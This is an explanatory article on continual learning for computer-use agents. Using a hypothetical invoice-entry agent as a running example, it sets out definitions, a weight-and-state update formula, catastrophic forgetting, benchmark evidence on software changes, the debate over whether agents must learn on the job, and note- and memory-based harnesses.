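# Continual learning for computer-use agents: why they may need to learn on the job, and how benchmarks measure it

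## Computer-use agents and what it means for one to keep learning

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and it looks at the screen, moves the pointer, types, opens files and often runs commands until it finishes the task or gives up. The agent is built around a large language model, which the developer normally leaves unchanged after release. Vendors keep redesigning their menus and firms keep rewriting their rules, so the agent has to handle the new versions with the same training. In continual learning, the agent instead keeps changing after release as a result of the work it does, and gets better at that work without losing what it could do before.

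A hypothetical firm uses an agent to enter supplier invoices in its accounting software. For each invoice, which arrives as a PDF, the agent opens a form, fills in the supplier, date, amounts and tax code, attaches the PDF and saves. In July the software vendor releases an update that moves the tax code from the main form to a second tab. After the update, an invoice can no longer be saved without a purchase order number, which the firm assigned when it ordered the goods.

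### How the agent enters one invoice

The accountant asks the agent to enter the morning's invoices. A program on the firm's side sends the model this request and a list of actions it can request. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, lists 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, zooming in on a region, clicking at a position, dragging, scrolling, typing text, pressing a key combination and waiting for something to load. The model often starts by requesting a screenshot, which the program captures and sends back. The model then returns an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top, where the screenshot shows a button for a new invoice. The program makes the click and sends a new screenshot. This repeats for the supplier's name, the date and the amounts until the model replies with text and no action, which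 the program treats as the end of the task.

An agent can easily skip checking the result of an action. The model can request several actions in one reply, and Anthropic tells developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because typed text goes into whatever field the previous click selected. But if the model clicks on blank space where the tax code field used to be, nothing happens and the program doesn't detect a failure. Only the next screenshot shows that the field is gone, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

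*Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, writes one turn of the loop as aₜ ∼ π(g, oₜ, mₜ). Here aₜ is the next action, g is the user's goal, oₜ is what the agent observes at that moment, and mₜ is what it has retained from earlier. π is the rule that chooses the action from these, and ∼ means that the choice involves some chance. If the agent reliably acts better in August than it did in June, given the same goal and screen, then either π or mₜ has changed. *OpenCUA* (2025), which provides open tools and data for building such agents, describes a whole task as a chain of these turns. The chain starts with an instruction, then alternates between states of the computer and actions until a last action declares success or failure. Researchers call this chain a trajectory, and agents can learn from trajectories.

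*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) separates agents that read screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard from agents that type commands and read the text output, and notes that both run the same loop. Commands give clearer feedback, since they usually return a code that shows whether they worked, whereas the agent has to interpret a screenshot of the accounting package. Commands also do more damage and are harder to undo. Many systems mix the two. For example, OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes a set-up in which the model writes short scripts for some steps and works from screenshots for others.

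### Weights, harness and persistent state

The harness is the program between the model and the accounting package. OpenAI describes it as the "hands on the keyboard and mouse", and Anthropic likewise stresses that Claude never connects to the computer directly. The harness also controls what the model reads. In Anthropic's sample code, it adds every reply and result to a list and sends the whole list with each new request. This list is the model's context, or current input, and it contains everything specific to the current invoice.

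The model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets, determine how it responds to the list and any other input. They normally stay fixed after release. So if the harness discards the list when the session ends, the model that opens the next invoice is unchanged, and it will have to work out again whatever it had figured out about the July form.

The harness can prevent this by keeping persistent state, which is information stored between tasks outside the model's weights. It can take the form of notes, memories of earlier sessions, or skills, which are stored procedures that the agent can use again. Not everything that survives on a disk counts. A saved invoice, for example, is a record in the firm's accounting package and would be there no matter who had typed it. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made of linked work assignments, makes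 the same distinction. It treats a record in an application as part of the environment, and a summary that the harness retrieves into the model's context as part of the harness.

### The update formula

Zhao and colleagues put both places where an agent can learn into one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the weights and s for the persistent state. The experience e is the data available to learn from, which includes records of the agent's actions and their results, with any corrections, scores or other feedback. U is the update procedure, which takes the old weights, the old state and the experience and returns new weights and a new state. The subscript n counts updates, not clicks or invoices, and an agent might enter two hundred invoices between one update and the next. U also has the subscript because the procedure itself may change over time.

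Suppose first that only the notes change. On the morning after the July update, the agent fills in the form as usual and presses save, but the package rejects the invoice because the purchase order number is missing. The agent searches the menus, finds a list of open orders, copies the number across and saves. The record of this task, including the error message, is e₀. The harness then asks the model what would have helped and stores the answer: *look up the purchase order number under open orders before filling in the form; the tax code is now on the second tab.* The new state s₁ is the old notes plus this one. The weights have not changed, so θ₁ = θ₀, and the formula reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). At the next invoice, the harness puts the note into the context, and the model acts differently because its input has changed.

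Now suppose the firm can retrain the model. It gathers the July trajectories, marks which invoices the accountant accepted, and trains the model to make the successful sequences of actions more likely. This time θ₁ differs from θ₀. The notes may stay as they were, or the state may hold some of the old trajectories for later training. After this training, the model goes to the list of open orders first even when its notes are empty.

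Deleting the notes would distinguish the two cases, because the agent that learned through its notes would struggle with the new form again and the retrained agent would not. A firm could also retrain an agent and let it keep notes, and the formula allows weights and state to change in a single update.

### A strict definition and a looser one

The formula doesn't require an update to improve the agent's work. If the agent concludes from one odd rejection that large invoices need a tax code of zero, and stores that as a rule, its state has changed as the formula describes, but the firm's tax return will be wrong. Strictly defined, then, continual learning is a lasting change to an agent's weights or persistent state, drawn from experience, that improves its later work while preserving its earlier abilities. Zhao and colleagues set a slightly weaker condition, since their updates only "aim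 to improve" later performance. A firm can check for actual improvement by comparing September's invoices with July's.

Continual learning has long included retaining old knowledge. The post *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* uses animals as its model, since they learn new skills while keeping old ones, and gives "lifelong learning" as another name for the field.

On LessWrong, a web forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, people use the term "continual learner" more loosely. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates while it is in use. An agent more or less either meets this definition or does not, but the strict conditions still apply as matters of degree: an agent is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, learns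 useful things efficiently and does not lose large parts of what it could already do. By this standard, a coding agent that keeps a file of instructions to itself is already a weak continual learner.

One objection to the strict version is that people forget too. An accountant who has not run a payroll for five years will be rusty, but nobody concludes that she is incapable of learning. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by requiring an agent to preserve only *useful* earlier capabilities. An agent can safely forget the old form once the whole firm has moved to the July version, but not while one subsidiary still uses the old one. Nobody can therefore say whether an agent meets the definition without specifying the work it still has to do.

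The strict definition is the right one for a claim that an agent is getting better at its job. The loose definition is useful because it also covers an agent whose notes have made it worse. Such an agent is not a continual learner in the strict sense, but it is no longer the agent that the firm tested and approved.

### Forgetting, plasticity and stability

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier ability caused by later learning. It happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so the weights that process invoices in foreign currency also process domestic ones. Training on new examples changes the weights to reduce errors on those examples, and if none of them involves a foreign currency, the training doesn't correct for any damage to the model's ability to handle one. The firm might retrain its model in August on a month of purely domestic invoices, see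 excellent results, and find in September that the agent mishandles the first invoice in dollars, which it would have processed correctly in spring. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the problem as notoriously tricky and mentions some evidence that larger language models may be more prone to it.

A learner has to balance plasticity, which is how well it takes in new information, with stability, which is how well it keeps and reuses old information. A model with frozen weights and no notes has perfect stability and no plasticity. A model retrained each night on only that day's invoices has plenty of plasticity but will probably forget much of what it learned before. IBM's introductory page *What is continual learning?* traces plasticity to the brain's capacity to adapt, and includes the ability to learn without forgetting in its definition. Keeping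 the two concepts separate is clearer, because a change to the training procedure can easily improve one at the expense of the other. Sometimes both improve at once, when practice on a new task also improves performance on an old one.

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a network that learns one thing after another can overwrite the first with the second, and called it catastrophic interference. During the 1990s Mark Ring, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell set out the broader goal of continual or lifelong learning, in which knowledge accumulates and earlier lessons make later ones easier. A group of methods for deep networks followed in 2016 and 2017. Some kept the new model's outputs close to the old one's (distillation) or penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks (regularisation). Others mixed old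 examples, or imitations of them, into the new training (replay), or added parts to the network for each new task. By Zhao and colleagues' account, agents began in 2023 to store reusable skills and lessons from feedback while the model itself stayed fixed; Reflexion and Voyager were early examples. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, point out that the methods designed to reduce forgetting assume good training data is available. For software an agent has never seen, someone, or the agent itself, must first produce that data.

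### One program or several

Xue and colleagues distinguish two situations by where the new tasks come from. In within-environment learning, all the tasks come from one program, whose interface and behaviour stay the same, but the tasks get harder or require different skills. The invoice agent does this when it moves on to credit notes, and then to invoices split across three departments. In cross-environment learning, the agent moves between programs that look and work differently, say from the accounting package to the firm's email client and then to a spreadsheet, and has to stay good at the earlier ones. It risks forgetting how to use the first program, since weeks can go by without a task there.

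The July update fits neither description neatly. The task is still to enter an invoice, but the program has changed. The environment is still familiar if the vendor has moved one field, but effectively new if the vendor has redrawn every screen. Unlike learning to use email, which adds to what the agent knew about invoices, the update makes some of the agent's old knowledge false. The agent has to stop looking for the tax code on the main form, and an agent with too much stability will keep looking there.

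### Neighbouring ideas

Several things that resemble continual learning lack one of its conditions, most often the requirement that the change should last.

A long context can improve an agent's work without continual learning in the sense used here. By the fortieth invoice of a session, the model has thirty-nine examples in its context and may well enter the fortieth better than the first. This is in-context learning, in which the model uses information in its current input while its weights stay unchanged. The benefit disappears when the session ends unless the harness carries the material, or a summary of it, into the next session, which makes it persistent state. Subramani and colleagues use a broader definition and count a context that lasts long enough as a weak form of continual learning. The difference matters little in practice, because a context that nobody ever clears does the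 same job as persistent state.

Retrying a failed task does not produce a lasting change either. An agent might read the package's message rejecting an invoice, correct the entry and succeed on the second attempt. The feedback helped with that invoice, but if the agent makes the same mistake the next morning, it has learned nothing. Letting the model think for longer or try several approaches before committing to one uses more computation but also leaves θ and s unchanged.

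Recall of past conversations has the opposite defect, because the information lasts but may not improve the agent's work. An agent may correctly answer that a supplier sent a corrected invoice in March and still put the tax code in the wrong place. Memory tests usually ask about earlier conversations, and Zhao and colleagues object that they don't show whether what the agent retained helps it do later tasks better. Recall is part of learning through notes, and it becomes continual learning when what the agent recalls helps it enter the next invoice better.

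Online learning and test-time training are harder to separate from continual learning, because an agent can do all three at once. In online learning, a system predicts, receives feedback, updates, and repeats as the data arrive, usually with the aim of making as few total errors as possible. It can meet that aim while losing old abilities, as long as the old tasks never return. Continual learning doesn't require updating on this schedule. IBM notes that some forms still train in batches, going over the same data several times, and an agent that updates once a month can satisfy the strict definition. In test-time training, a system builds a small training exercise from the input it has to handle and adjusts itself before answering. The invoice agent might adapt to an unfamiliar screen this way, but this can count as continual learning only if the agent keeps the adjustment for later tasks.

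An agent can keep learning for years without recursive self-improvement, which also requires it to improve the U in the formula. When the agent stores a note about purchase order numbers, it knows more about invoices but still learns the same way. Suppose it also stores a new rule for making notes, such as trying each one on the next three invoices and deleting it if it does not help. That rule is part of sₙ₊₁, but it also changes the next update, Uₙ₊₁. If later lessons become more reliable as a result, the agent has improved how it learns.

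### Three hard cases

*An agent saves a file and reopens it.* On Friday, the agent is halfway through a batch of invoices and saves a spreadsheet of the remaining ones to the shared drive. On Monday it opens the spreadsheet and continues. This is continuity of work. The file is part of the environment, and a temporary clerk could have used it equally well. If the agent instead saves instructions for handling the new form, and the harness loads them before every batch, the file is persistent state, and it counts as learning if the batches go better. The distinction depends on what the firm would lose if someone deleted the file, not on the file's format or location. Without the spreadsheet, the firm would lose track of which invoices remain, whereas without the instructions, the agent would get worse at invoices it has yet to see.

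Suppose the vendor sends a manual for the July version, and an administrator installs it where the harness will always find it. The agent's state has changed, the change lasts, and the work improves. Zhao and colleagues give two answers to whether this is learning from experience. Where they introduce the formula, e may include material that somebody provides from outside, so the manual would qualify. Their definition for agents based on language models refers to records of interaction and feedback, so the manual would not qualify. The second answer is more useful, because otherwise every change an administrator makes to an agent's settings would count as the agent's learning. The agent can still learn by using the manual. If it finds that one step fails in this firm because the menu is switched off, and records a workaround, it has learned that correction. It has also learned something if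 it writes a note because the accountant saw it fail and told it what to do.

*The vendor ships a new model every month.* *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a blog post, imagines Anthropic adding successful sessions from its coding agent to the training data for the next model, and releasing such a model monthly. The author allows that the result might be a very powerful coding agent but denies that this is continual learning. The answer depends largely on whose learning is meant. For the vendor, the line of models does change through experience, with n counted in months. For the firm with the invoices, it depends on whether its own sessions were in the training data. If they weren't, nothing its agent went through in July contributed to the change, and the firm has simply received a replacement. If they were, the lesson about purchase order numbers reaches the agent some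 weeks late, mixed in with the sessions of every other customer, and the new model may not learn a rule peculiar to this one firm at all. Meanwhile, the agent keeps making the same mistake unless its harness has kept a note.

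## Why an agent at work would need to keep learning

The firm could leave its invoice agent exactly as the developer released it. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. No training run covers the software and procedures of every workplace.
2. That software and those procedures change after the model's release.
3. An agent that retains nothing from its work repeats its mistakes, and repeats the exploration it needed to get past them.
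4. Broader training, longer contexts and written instructions will not close the gap.

If all four claims are true, a firm that wants a competent agent needs one that keeps learning. Huan Sun took this view in *Smarter and Safer Every Day*, a talk at Stanford in April 2026, saying that agents in real use must continually adapt to situations they have not met before. Experiments on existing agents can test the claims about coverage, change and forgetting. Most of the disagreement is about the remaining claim, that nothing else will close the gap, which partly concerns agents nobody has built yet.

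### Gaps in what training covers

There are millions of desktop and web applications, and Xue and colleagues argue that no developer can train on all of them. They give the example of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from February 2025, which completed 37% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work on Linux. It completed only 10% in ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software such as an astronomy viewer. The comparison is imperfect because the scientific tasks may be harder for anyone, and newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7.

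A newer benchmark, *OS-Omni*, deals with that problem better. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 tasks for each of six platforms and revised them where the number of steps a person would need differed too much between platforms. They then tested current models, which worked from screenshots, and people with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

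| | Linux | Android | Web | Windows | macOS | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6 | 72.6 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 77.1 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8 | 66.7 | 81.3 | 58.3 | 39.6 | 18.8 |

Gemini 4 Argon solves almost all the Linux tasks but less than a fifth of the iOS tasks. People do about equally well on both, so the iOS tasks are not much harder in themselves. A regional accounting package, or a firm's own rule about purchase order numbers, will be far rarer in any training data than iOS. In *OSExpert* (2026), a benchmark of professional software skills, existing agents succeeded on at most 10% of tasks on interfaces new to them.

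These results show real gaps, but a developer could fill many of them by training on more iOS tasks. The case for learning on the job is strongest for procedures that exist only inside one firm, because the developer has never seen them.

### What an update does to an agent that stays the same

Xue and colleagues at Ohio State and Berkeley measured how much worse a fixed agent performs when its surroundings change. The OSWorld benchmark normally runs on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with one particular release of the LibreOffice office suite. The researchers tested agents with the latest release, LibreOffice 26, and with LibreOffice 4, whose interface is very different. They also ran the default release on Windows and, separately, lowered the screen resolution to 1280 by 800 pixels. Every change lowered the success rate, and the largest drop was 51% relative to the original rate.

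The study behind that figure tested two small open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which solved 6.5% and 15.3% of 107 spreadsheet tasks before anything changed. A 51% drop from the higher rate would mean solving about eight tasks instead of sixteen. LibreOffice 4 is also an old release, so that part of the experiment tested a downgrade. Stronger agents may cope better. *UI-Mate* (2026), which introduces another open agent, lists UI-TARS-1.5 at 25.4% on a revised edition of OSWorld and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. The experiment doesn't show how far GPT-5.5's score would fall after the same change.

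*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies web redesigns using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate different eras of web design. It sets the same 231 goals on every version. Qwen-3 VL 8B, reading screenshots with labels on the items it could select, succeeded on 2.6% of tasks in its worst version and 21.4% in its best. When the same model read the page's code instead, its success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8%. People scored 97.1% on every version. Ishmam and Marino suggest that redesigns change how a page looks more than they change the underlying code. If so, a redesign may disrupt an invoice agent less if the agent can read the form's structure as well as see the form.

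Reading a page's structure doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle changes to the interface, though. *RealGUINoise* (2026) disturbed the visible interface and found that Claude Computer Use, which clicks at positions on the screen, did 6.6% worse, while Browser-Use, which selects page elements, did 41.4% worse. The two agents differ in many other ways, and the study treats the comparison as exploratory.

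Software updates can also make a fixed agent's work easier. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) examined successive releases of the interfaces that let other programs control applications such as QGIS, a mapping program. With newer releases, agents generally became more accurate and spent less of their effort searching for the right operation, because the newer interfaces described their operations better and offered more ready-made ones. However, all these experiments changed software rather than workplace rules. When the firm starts to require purchase order numbers, an agent may read the new form correctly and still not know where the numbers come from.

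### What it costs to forget

An agent with fixed weights and no notes starts afresh every morning. The open question is how expensive that is.

Suppose that finding each purchase order number takes the invoice agent eight extra steps. Over two hundred invoices, it spends 1,600 steps rediscovering what it could have read in one line of notes. Agents are already slow, taking roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on the tasks in *OSExpert*. Undetected mistakes do more harm than slowness. The accounting package rejects an invoice with no order number, but it may accept one with a wrong tax code, and then the agent can repeat the error on every invoice until someone notices.

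Such an agent does not reliably repeat its successes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the same OSWorld tasks several times and found that an agent could succeed once and then fail, even though neither the task nor the model had changed. They attribute this to chance during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in how the agent approaches the task. A note about what worked earlier might reduce the variation in approach, but it would do less about ambiguous instructions, for which they recommend letting the agent ask for clarification.

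Agents are often compared with new employees, but there is little evidence behind the comparison. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people often say their employees are not net productive for six months or more. He cites no study, and the remark is about whole jobs, where a new employee also has to learn whom to ask and whom to avoid.

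Dwarkesh Patel gives an example from his own writing, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel sometimes drafts an essay with a model, passage by passage. The first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites them and shows the model his versions. After about four paragraphs, the suggestions become good, but when the session ends, the model loses this improvement. This is one person's account, and it is about writing rather than computer use.

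### The bet on broader training

Patel argues against a view he attributes to the AI labs, which relies on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks the successful attempts, and training makes the actions in them more likely. He says the labs are betting that a model trained this way on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will become good at solving problems in general. It would learn to keep making progress for weeks on an open-ended task, despite errors and ambiguity.

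An agent with that skill would not need to remember the July update. It would read the error message, guess that the order numbers were still available somewhere, check two menus and carry on. It might have to repeat this search every morning, but the firm would hardly care if it took only a few seconds.

Critics usually complain that such training needs enormous amounts of data. Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as people do. Defenders of the bet reply that the lab trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. They say users care about how quickly the model learns within a session, which has been improving. They also argue that language researchers once had a list of supposedly fundamental problems, which were solved when labs trained large models with enough computing power.

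Test results support this view. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that when OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model solved 12.24% of its tasks and people solved 72.36%. By July 2026, the best agents had passed 85% on the revised edition. Several of the above-human scores came with new model releases, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), so better models have taken agents a long way without any learning at a particular firm. However, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) argues that the old tasks are short and narrow, and agents do far worse on its longer ones.

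New tasks offer a rough check on whether the skill is general. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications and compared each model's score on them with its published OSWorld score. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld and 68.3% on the new tasks, while GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model specialised for computer use, fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but both models faced the same change, and GPT-5.4's score fell much less. GPT-5.4 is also a much bigger system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of varied training from that of size.

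Ishmam and Marino tested varied training more directly by holding back one version of their websites. Qwen-3 4B, a small model that reads text, scored 18.8% on the fifth version, which resembles today's web, before any training on these sites. After training on the oldest version alone, it scored 9.7% there. But after training on the first five versions, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, which was held out of training, up from 23.0%. Llama-3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 26.2% on the same test, while a variant of Qwen that reasons at length before acting fell from 29.5% to 27.9%. Training on five versions also gave the models more examples than training on one, and more examples generally helped in their experiments. Still, this was a very small test of the labs' bet, and two of the three models improved.

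### Practice needs a copy of the world

Patel thinks computer use has improved much more slowly than coding and mathematics, even though a program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. He grants that models are trained on less high-quality visual data and that video fills up the context faster. But his main explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many agents can practice it at once. To train a model to add a feature to a program, a lab can have a thousand agents try it on identical copies of the program. It can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. The lab has to build imitations of Amazon, Slack and Gmail instead, which Patel describes as slow manual work.

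The results on the six platforms fit his explanation well. At least two of the three leading models beat people on Linux, Android and the web, but all three trail people on Windows, macOS and iOS. Shen and colleagues note that anyone running their benchmark has to activate Windows and needs Apple hardware for macOS and iOS, so the systems on which agents do badly are also the ones that are hard to copy thousands of times. The explanation remains a guess, because Shen and colleagues did not test it and peculiarities of phones, such as picker wheels, might also affect the results.

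Patel's claim about slow progress has held up less well, given the rise in OSWorld scores, and he himself allows that computer use "may soon be solved". The manual work is also shrinking, as he expected once models could write convincing imitations. In the *OpenComputer* project, Wei and colleagues had an AI agent write a checker for each application, a program that inspects the application's files, settings and internal data. They tried each checker on about 15 easier tasks, used a second model's verdicts to find its faults, and had them repaired. The system then generated the benchmark's tasks and the files they needed. *cua-speedrun* notes that developers of specialised computer-use models now often train them in checkable environments generated at scale.

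But he thinks the same obstacle will remain in work that nobody can simulate. A lab can't replay a court case or an election a thousand times with one decision changed, and the result may take months or years to arrive. An agent would have to learn such work from a small amount of messy experience. Even in accounts payable, which looks much easier, a lab can imitate the accounting package but not a particular firm's suppliers and managers. One supplier may always send a corrected invoice a week later, and a manager may want to see anything over a certain amount.

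As Patel says, it is an open empirical question whether skills practised on copies carry over to work like this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the sceptics some support in November 2025 when he told Patel that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz doubts that lifelong learning differs importantly from what reinforcement learning already does. If he is right, the dispute is mainly about where the training data come from and when.

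Patel also argues that labs waste most of what their models could learn from use. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, and says that almost nothing from that work improves the model, although only real use reveals what organisations want and which mistakes the model makes there. This is a good reason for a lab to want a model that learns from use, but it doesn't show that an agent without such learning will fail at processing invoices.

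### Six months in a context window

If an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps an agent could keep six months of work in its context. Every morning it would start with the full record of what it had done and how the accountant had responded. Nobody would have to retrain the model, and the firm could read the record or delete parts of it. Patel presents this idea as part of the labs' case and points out that changes in model design have already made contexts far longer.

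In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said models tend to do worse with long inputs because a developer may train a model at a short context length and then serve it at a long one. Patel takes this as a hint that skill learned on short tasks does not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was describing a mismatch between two lengths, which a developer can reduce by training on longer inputs if it is willing to pay for them.

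The objection about scale is more serious. For every piece of text or image in its context, a model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and this store grows with the context. Patel argues that the store can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. He says people instead compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases.

This is an argument against having a single model learn from millions of customers through its context. One firm's agent has to hold only its own history, but even that is large. Suppose it enters 200 invoices a day and takes 15 screenshots for each. After 120 working days, it will have 360,000 screenshots. If each screenshot uses a thousand tokens, the units in which a model reads its input, the record will be 360 million tokens long. Current test set-ups keep much less. Shen and colleagues gave their agents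 the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. Xue and colleagues kept only the two latest images from a task's history to save context.

A sensible harness would keep the error messages and the accountant's corrections rather than store everything, including thousands of screenshots of the same form. The saved material is persistent state, so the agent is still learning from its work. Patel uses "continual learning" to mean updating the weights. A good enough long context would make those updates unnecessary, but the agent would still need to retain what it learns.

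### Instructions, new releases and easier software

The easiest alternative is to tell the agent what it needs to know. Two sentences from the accountant would cover the July update. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Patel's disappearing writing lessons. He calls the problem a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could have put far more work into setting up his tools.

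*TimeWarp* provides evidence that sufficiently general instructions can still work after a website has been completely redesigned several times. To collect training data, Ishmam and Marino had people refine a plan for each goal while looking at only one version of the site. The plans described what to achieve at each stage and left out anything specific to that version. A stronger agent then followed them on all six versions and succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks. It was also given the desired outcome of each task, which an agent at work usually lacks, so the figure overstates how well it would do on the job.

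Instructions work only if somebody knows what to write. The accountant knows about the purchase order rule because the firm made it, but she may not know that the vendor has moved the tax code until invoices start to go wrong. She also has to find and remove instructions that are no longer true. This is a reasonable amount of work for a few stable rules. As exceptions accumulate, the firm will want the agent to write down its own corrections, which is a way of learning through notes.

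Periodic retraining by the vendor suits changes in popular software. If thousands of firms use the same accounting package, one round of training on the July version helps them all. Retraining improved the small agents that Xue and colleagues had tested on changed software. But it comes some time after the software changes, and it doesn't teach the agent a firm's private rules. Retraining can also hurt firms that have not updated. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on the sixth version of their sites and then on the first, their performance on the sixth dropped.

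Software makers could reduce the need for learning by describing their programs more clearly. The gains in *A Decade in a Day* came partly from clearer descriptions of what each operation does. An agent that can look up a good description has less to remember about the program, although the software maker can't describe the firm's own rules.

### Which premises hold

The evidence supports the claim that training leaves gaps, since agents that beat people on Linux fall far behind them on iOS. It also supports the claim that change can hurt a fixed agent, though the clearest measurements come from small models and the effect of a changed procedure is untested. An agent that keeps nothing from its work will forget it, but how much this harms a working firm is known only from examples and anecdotes.

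The claim that only continual learning will close the gap is a forecast, and so is the labs' bet against it. For widely used software, the evidence so far leans towards the labs. Agents have improved quickly through better models, and developers can now generate practice environments that they once had to build by hand. The claim is more plausible for knowledge specific to one workplace. However well it reasons, a general model can't deduce that this firm changed its rule in July. It has to find out or be told, and the information then has to be available for the next invoice. A person could maintain it as written instructions. Patel and his critics are betting on whether agents will have to gather such information themselves, and whether it will ever have to be trained into the model's weights.

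## Learning without changing the model, through notes, memories and skills

An agent can learn through its persistent state alone, as the invoice agent did when it stored a note about the July form. The firm can read such notes, correct them, and keep them when it switches to another model.

Suppose that since July the invoice agent has found purchase order numbers under a menu called Open orders. In October the vendor renames the menu Commitments. The agent looks for the old name and tries three wrong menus before finding the numbers. Whether it has to search again for the next invoice depends on what the harness saves.

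*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways for a harness to keep experience: keeping the whole history, giving the model a notepad, using the program Mem0 to extract and retrieve memories, and using ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) to maintain a playbook. The costs below are for GPT-5.4 working through about 300 problems in six areas, such as querying an unfamiliar database.

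| | What the harness keeps | When it writes | What the model reads later | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything | Throughout the work | All of it | $18.4 |
| Notepad | The model's own notes | Every turn | The latest notes | $14.3 |
| Mem0 | Short extracted memories | Every step | The ten most relevant | $18.3 |
| ACE | A playbook of separate entries | After each problem | The playbook | $62.8 |

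### Keeping the whole history

The simplest harness never clears the model's context. When the next invoice arrives, the context still contains the October search, which shows that the numbers were under Commitments. Because everything is kept, nobody has to predict which details will matter. This may be why full history did better than the dedicated memory systems on most of the tasks that Asawa and colleagues set.

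The record makes every request longer until it no longer fits in the context, and the harness then has to cut or summarise it. Models can struggle to use the context effectively well before that point. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites Paulsen, who studied 18 models and found that they could effectively use much less context than the advertised maximum.

A model can also give too much weight to the latest result. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, an agent forecast furniture sales and received a score after each round. It decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted almost no growth for five years. The next score was slightly lower, and the agent switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year for the bed frame. This tendency would help with the renamed menu, where the latest experience is the correct one, but it would hurt if the accountant had approved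 a one-off exception that morning.

### A notepad that the model rewrites

With a notepad, the model revises a page of notes at each turn, and the harness puts the latest version into the next input. After the October search, the model can replace "Open orders" with "Commitments" in its notes and leave out the three wrong menus.

The shorter input doesn't always save money, because the model also has to write the notes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad cost $31.5 per run, compared with $30.4 for the full history.

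Rewriting can also destroy old lessons. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this, which they call context collapse, from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated everyday applications. A model had built up 18,282 tokens of advice and was 66.7% accurate. At the next step it rewrote this advice as 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without any advice. Similarly, the invoice agent could lose its instructions for invoices in dollars when it rewrites its notes to correct the menu name. The accountant might not notice until the next such invoice went wrong.

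Good notes don't help if the model doesn't use them. In another of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, an agent estimated survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of clinical studies. By the fifteenth study, its notepad held relevant evidence from earlier ones, but the agent treated 28 of the groups as belonging to a different study and gave them all the same estimates, for a score of 0.005.

### Memories that a program extracts and retrieves

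Mem0 extracts short memories from each step and stores them outside the model's input. Before a new step, it retrieves the most relevant ones and adds them to the input. Asawa and colleagues set it to retrieve ten. The store can therefore grow without making every input longer, although the harness still has to extract memories and search the store.

Systems of this kind usually judge relevance by similarity of meaning. They turn each text into a list of numbers and look for stored lists close to the one for the current step. After the October update, the store might hold two memories:

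- *Purchase order numbers are under Open orders.*
- *The Open orders menu is now called Commitments.*

When the agent reaches an empty purchase order field, the old memory is the closer match. If the store also holds many memories about particular suppliers' purchase orders, the new one may come eleventh, and the model won't see it. The agent will then look for Open orders again, even though its harness has recorded the right answer. A better memory would have put the whole lesson in one place: *since October, purchase order numbers are under Commitments.*

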